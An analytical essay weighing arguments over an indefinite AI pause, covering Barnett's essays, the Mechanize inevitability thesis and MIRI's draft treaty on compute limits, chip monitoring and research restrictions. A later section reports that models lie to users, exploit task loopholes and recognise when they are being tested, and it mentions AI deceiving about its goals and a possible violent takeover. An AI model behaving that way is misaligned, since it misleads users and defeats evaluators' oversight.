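Most of Heninger's evidence concerns global pauses of about fifty years. He reports that Barnett thought gradually tightening regulation within existing institutions might achieve a pause that long, but that a 1,000-year pause would need something more dramatic. This is a large concession, because Barnett's essay had suggested that a pause of more than "a few decades" would plausibly require a global police state, and fifty years is at or beyond that limit.

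For the longer period, Heninger doubts that a police state would do better than ordinary laws. To last 1,000 years, any institution has to convince each new generation that it is worth keeping. He thinks the Soviet Union fell because even its elite had stopped believing in it. A less coercive institution might last longer if it were better at persuading people.

### The 2025 essay on inevitability

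Two years later, Barnett took up the historical argument again with his Mechanize co-founders, Besiroglu and Erdil. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop, and in what order. In their view, a ban might delay an invention but could not prevent it.

Their first evidence is that separate inventors often reach the same result at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. The authors also point to the Aztecs, who had irrigation, monumental stone buildings and professional armies when the Spanish arrived, despite more than 10,000 years of separation from the Old World.

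They explain why some bans appear to work. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because people could burn coal, oil or gas instead. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They argue that a fair test of whether countries would keep a ban without being forced needs a technology that has no good substitute and quickly brings a large advantage.

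Barnett and colleagues' main example is nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite efforts to stop their spread. They also describe how smugglers took British machine designs abroad in the early nineteenth century, when exporting industrial machinery was illegal. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a built-in government backdoor, but encryption software spread over the internet and the policy collapsed within five years. They expect AI to be at least as hard to restrain, because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work.

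All three examples involve copying something that already existed. Britain already had the machines, programmers had already written the encryption software, and most nuclear powers built their first bomb after the United States had shown that it was possible. The examples are strong evidence that governments would struggle to contain advanced AI once somebody had built it, but weaker evidence that a ban would fail to prevent its creation in the first place. Heninger thinks regulation works best at that earlier stage.

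#### Drago's and Kulveit's criticisms

In *Technocalvinism* (2025), Luke Drago objects that the argument starts as a claim about technology in general and ends as a claim about technologies that give a decisive advantage. He also considers it unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say of any abandoned technology that its advantage was not decisive. Drago has a commercial interest in the dispute too, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to assist people instead of replacing them.

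He is right about the shift, but the narrower claim can be tested if people agree beforehand on what counts as a good substitute and a quick advantage. Testing it is difficult because few technologies meet both conditions, and the clearest examples are weapons.

Drago offers counterexamples to the broader claim. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, and builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. His main example of steering is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. Barnett and colleagues could accept that example, since they agree that substitutes make restraint easier. But they deny that AI that assists workers could compete in the long run with AI that replaces them. Drago thinks it might, but admits he cannot guarantee it.

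He also argues that people who truly believed in inevitability would not need to recruit anyone, yet the essay ends with an appeal for software engineers. This is his weakest point, because somebody can believe an event is certain and still want it to happen sooner, and the authors say the choice people have is whether to hasten it.

Jan Kulveit, who studies how AI could gradually deprive people of power, objected that Mechanize's argument leaves out the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together and so choose which technologies to develop. A critic replied that such a change might take centuries, while AI poses a problem for the next few decades. Kulveit also suggested that people who have staked their careers on automation will find reasons to believe that they have no choice. Mechanize's business is automating work, which is a good reason to check its argument carefully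 but does not make the argument wrong.

### Whether the 2023 and 2025 positions fit together

Much of what Barnett wrote in 2023 is compatible with the later essay. He already thought AI development would eventually continue unless a world government stopped it. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a technology. A ban could therefore last thirty years and count as an indefinite pause, but still only postpone AI.

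His statements about nuclear power are harder to reconcile. In 2023 he used the stagnation of the American nuclear industry as a model of how strict rules could bring AI to a standstill. In 2025 he and his co-authors said that nuclear power is weak evidence about whether people can control technology, because it has substitutes. If so, it should also be weak evidence about whether regulators could hold back AI, which would leave one of his three routes to a long pause without its main example.

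The sharpest conflict is over permanent stagnation. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett warned that a stable world government might prevent advanced AI from ever being built. Over centuries, its citizens might come to see stagnation as natural, until some other disaster destroyed them. He did not find this "particularly plausible", but thought it worth mentioning. It cannot happen if humanity will develop AI regardless of what it chooses now.

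One way to reconcile the two is to assume that the 2025 argument applies only to a world of competing states. Competition puts a country that gives up a useful technology at a disadvantage, and a world government would remove that competition. But the authors do not state this condition, and they write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now".

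Whether AI is inevitable affects Barnett's case against a pause. If it is, a ban would eventually fail, which supports his claim that a long pause is infeasible. But there would also be less reason to worry about a permanent police state, at least one that succeeds in holding AI back. If a world government could hold AI back, the danger he described in 2023 remains, but AI is not inevitable.

Barnett's view of what people should do has changed more clearly. In 2023 he was unsure about brief pauses. By 2025 he and his co-authors wanted to speed up full automation, mainly for the wealth and medical cures they expect from it. When Kulveit said his outlook had changed, Barnett agreed that his views had shifted on several questions but said Kulveit was exaggerating the change. He added that he did not think a pause would meaningfully reduce the chance of a violent AI takeover.

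That last claim does not follow from inevitability. Even if advanced AI is inevitable, a twenty-year delay could affect who builds it and how much they know about controlling it. Many people would also die during the delay from diseases that AI might have cured.

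## The enforcement regime that pause advocates propose, and its price

In 2023 Matthew Barnett used Bostrom's neck tags to illustrate how governments might enforce a long ban. Pause advocates have since drafted something quite different. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles of treaty text meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues, who include Peter Barnett, work at MIRI.

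The agreement would have no end date and might last for decades, so it would probably count as an indefinite pause in Matthew Barnett's sense. Its drafters would lift it once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

### Limits on training

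The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers could train anything below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between the two limits, they would have to show their code and data to inspectors beforehand and use only methods from an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site, and either country's inspectors could refuse the run.

People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The body running the agreement could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

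The ban would cover models of a size companies already build. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the limit is this cautious because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would need.

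The upper limit is also the amount of computing that Matthew Barnett estimates it would take to train a human-level system with methods as efficient as human learning. The drafters chose it because they did not expect the methods of 2025 to produce a dangerous model with that much computing. If Barnett is right, the limit is safe only while methods remain well short of human efficiency, and governments would have to keep lowering it as methods improved.

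### Finding chips and dealing with violators

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and place it in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Companies would keep their chips, although some with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

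Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A patient violator could therefore complete a banned training run on a cluster small enough to escape routine monitoring. A lower limit on cluster size would prevent this, but they already expect clusters of 16 to be hard to find. They think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

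Another weakness is that the United States or China could block a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. The two countries would initially make up the council that governs the agreement, and such an inspection would need the consent of both. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country run its own intelligence effort and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

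Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out. If any country seemed to be building superintelligence, members would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or bomb its AI facilities, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

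This is much less than a world government, but it still carries the risk of war that worried Matthew Barnett. The drafters cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. They also admit that sanctions failed to stop North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. That failure is especially worrying for their plan because they believe a single superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

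### Why the draft also restricts research

The drafters largely agree with Matthew Barnett about the effect of better methods. They use Ho and colleagues' estimate that computing needs fall threefold each year. If that continued, they write, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous." They are not sure that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be morally undesirable to try. Peter Barnett likewise expects controls on computing to fail at that point.

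Pause advocates propose that governments ban or closely monitor research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

Matthew Barnett warned that stopping algorithmic progress would mean policing free speech, and the drafters' own precedents show that his concern is serious. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

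Pause advocates also cite the American export controls on encryption, which lasted until 1996, as a precedent. Matthew Barnett and his Mechanize co-founders cite the same episode as an example of a government failing to contain software. It shows that a democracy can pass such rules, but gives little reason to think they would work.

### How inspectors would check researchers

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments could gain confidence that others were obeying the research rules.

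| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, sting operations |
| Organisations that declare themselves | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, monitoring software on work devices |
| Monitored chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, allowing only approved models to run |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research |

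Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful against secret projects. Governments could start using both quickly, whereas many of the checks on chips still need a lot of development. Secret projects are easier to detect while few people can advance the field. Scher puts their number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

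Small experiments are harder to detect. Scher cites an earlier study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing. That is half of what the draft agreement would leave unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

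If Gundlach and colleagues' results hold, a secret group would still need larger training runs to find out which of its ideas were worth using. If it tested those ideas on a large monitored cluster, inspectors could spot the unfamiliar code. The restrictions would therefore do more to stop people from using discoveries than from making them. They would protect much less against a government with a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

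### How fast the chip limit would shrink

If computing needs fall threefold a year, the largest cluster that governments can safely leave unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. The limit would drop from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years (3^2.5 ≈ 16). At 2025 prices, inspectors would then be looking for single chips worth about $30,000.

Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the limit would take about 25 years to reach one chip.

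This calculation is only illustrative, and its result depends heavily on the assumptions. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year, the limit would fall to one chip in 14 months without restrictions and in 12 years with them. Progress might also slow less than effort does, because researchers in a large field often duplicate one another's work. If it slowed only in proportion to the square root of effort, the 25 years would become eight. A single discovery could also use up much of the margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut computing needs 7.2-fold, enough to lower a 16-chip limit to about two.

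Even the 25-year result is compatible with Matthew Barnett's warning, since he thought a pause would need a police state only if it lasted more than a few decades. Research restrictions might usefully delay the choice between ending the pause and accepting a police state, but they would not remove it unless they stopped progress almost completely or researchers solved alignment in the meantime.

AI systems that can do research would undermine Scher's guess, which relies on people's fear of punishment and investors' reluctance to fund illegal work. Someone with a capable model could run many copies of it without hiring anybody. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but no rare experts. He sees an advantage in that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral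 objections than closely monitoring people. But inspectors could monitor only the chips they knew about.

### A limit that rises instead

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, posted in January 2025, makes a milder proposal. It treats stopping AI indefinitely as unacceptable and sets out in detail how a limit on training could rise every year, an idea that Lukas Gloor had raised in 2023. Companies would register their plans, and on 1 January a regulator would permit larger training runs. The regulator would test all models submitted by 30 June together and approve the safe ones on 31 December, so a company would gain nothing by finishing early. If no model passed, the regulator would postpone the next increase.

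Companies could sell approved models with few restrictions. But the author concedes the plan does not deal with dangerous models that need far less computing power than the leading ones. He trusts a regulator to measure computing power, but not to recognise an important new method. One commenter expected the regulator to stop approving models as they approached superintelligence, because any such model would be at least somewhat dangerous. The rising limit could then become an indefinite pause through the regulatory route Matthew Barnett described.

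### Whether the agreement would lead to authoritarian rule

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse central control over AI computing and the power to track researchers. They think racing to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They say a halt would leave time to create institutions that could prevent this.

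That is a good argument against an unregulated race, but Matthew Barnett proposed licences and compulsory insurance, either of which might restrain a company without banning its research. The drafters reply that regulators, like companies, do not know how to align advanced AI. If so, a licence might fail to prevent a catastrophe, but that does not show that licensing would lead to more authoritarian rule than the drafters' own plan.

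The draft would at first mainly affect data centres, chip factories and AI researchers, while Bostrom's tags would record everyone. But the effect on researchers could be severe. Foreign officials could interview them, and governments could track where they worked. The drafters suggest governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher warns that bad actors could use some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

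Including China poses another difficulty, because the draft would give it a veto over the rules. In later forum comments, Matthew Barnett called a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime an important danger and said China currently seemed more likely than the United States to create one, though he still preferred cooperation with China to a reckless race. Leaving China out would defeat the purpose of the pause, since the drafters estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

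The amount of surveillance the agreement needed would depend largely on whether the research restrictions held. Governments could leave ordinary computer users alone while they did, but if the restrictions failed, leaders would have to extend monitoring to ordinary computers or let the ban lapse. The drafters foresee that some leaders might then consider building superintelligence themselves before a secret project did.

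### How much evidence would justify it

Matthew Barnett thinks a clearly imminent catastrophe would justify a police state, but he argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that the evidence of 2023 did not show one. An influential older argument held that human values were too complex to specify, so a powerful machine would pursue the wrong goals. Barnett replies that GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on most of the nuances of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult.

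Barnett accepted that an AI might deceive people about its goals. But he saw no strong reason to expect its motives to go wrong in new situations if its other abilities carried over well. He also thought companies would have a financial incentive to train AI to be kind and patient. Manheim replied in the comments that current systems had no motives, so their good behaviour was no evidence of how motives would carry over.

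Some of the later evidence supports Manheim's caution. Scher and colleagues report that developers have tried and failed to stop models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks. In 2026 Scher added that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that evaluators have no reliable way to handle this. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed in 2023. Because these findings come from real systems, they partly answer Matthew Barnett's complaint that the case for catastrophe was too abstract.

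They do not show that a catastrophe is clearly imminent. Peter Barnett himself wrote in 2026 that existing systems were not catastrophically dangerous, and his plan would let people keep using them. But he based that judgment mainly on the systems' capabilities rather than their trustworthiness, and he thought companies might soon build dangerous ones.

The two men disagree most about timing. Matthew Barnett wants strong evidence before governments take extreme measures. Peter Barnett argues that governments will get no reliable warning before they lose the ability to act, because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. If he is right, governments that waited for the evidence Matthew Barnett wants might act too late for their controls to work. Scher and colleagues add that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt.

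Governments could avoid part of this conflict by preparing for a halt without imposing one yet. Peter Barnett recommends that they build location tracking into new chips, keep chip production concentrated and require companies to report what their models can do. These steps would not need a police state, though they would make a later ban easier to impose.

### What a delay would cost

Matthew Barnett's other main objection is that people would lose the benefits of AI during a pause. In 2023 he wrote that AI might make people several orders of magnitude richer and speed up cures for ageing and disease. He cited work by the economist Chad Jones suggesting that a surprisingly high risk to humanity's survival might be worth accepting to get AI sooner.

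Matthew Barnett identifies four assumptions behind Bostrom's calculation in favour of very long delays. The calculation assumes that two equally large galaxies full of people are exactly twice as good as one, that replacing everyone alive with other people carries no moral cost, that a long delay does not change how valuable the eventual civilisation is, and that welfare in the distant future counts as much as welfare today. Barnett finds the third assumption especially weak. He argues that if human values are fragile enough for AI to ruin them, a million years of cultural and biological change could ruin them too.

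In his later comments, Barnett no longer relies on rejecting Bostrom's framework. He thinks the effect of delay on the very distant future is too uncertain to decide the matter, while the benefit of faster progress to people alive today is much clearer. He writes that if AI comes many years later, many of his relatives could die before AI-assisted cures arrive. He therefore considers acceleration acceptable if developers also take adequate safety measures.

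This argument depends on Barnett's view of the danger. He acknowledges that concern for people alive today favours speed only if the risk of an AI catastrophe is low or a delay would do little to reduce it, since a catastrophe would kill them too. One commenter on the 2023 essay thought that even a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure of AI safety would make a pause of several decades worthwhile.

By 2026 Matthew Barnett had broadened his case against a pause, arguing that AI would eventually drive most economic growth, so pausing it would be like pausing electricity in 1880. He also questioned whether the threat from AI was new. He wrote that the spread of farming could have looked like the end of the world to hunter-gatherers, and many of their cultures did disappear. He argued that future AI systems might have lives that matter too, so human extinction need not end everything valuable. He still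 said it would be a terrible tragedy if AI turned violent against people.

The comparison with farming may show that some value can survive the end of one group, but it gives people no reason to accept their own destruction. It also depends on AI systems having experiences worth caring about, which Barnett mostly assumes without arguing for it.

One commenter disputed the economic claim. He expected growth to exceed 5% a year even if AI stopped becoming more intelligent in 2027, because companies would keep finding uses for it, especially in robots. Matthew Barnett was very sceptical. He pointed out that training robots also takes a lot of computing power, so a limit on chips would slow them too, though less than language models. MIRI's draft would allow research on robots for specific tasks, but it would restrict the work on general-purpose AI that more flexible robots might need.
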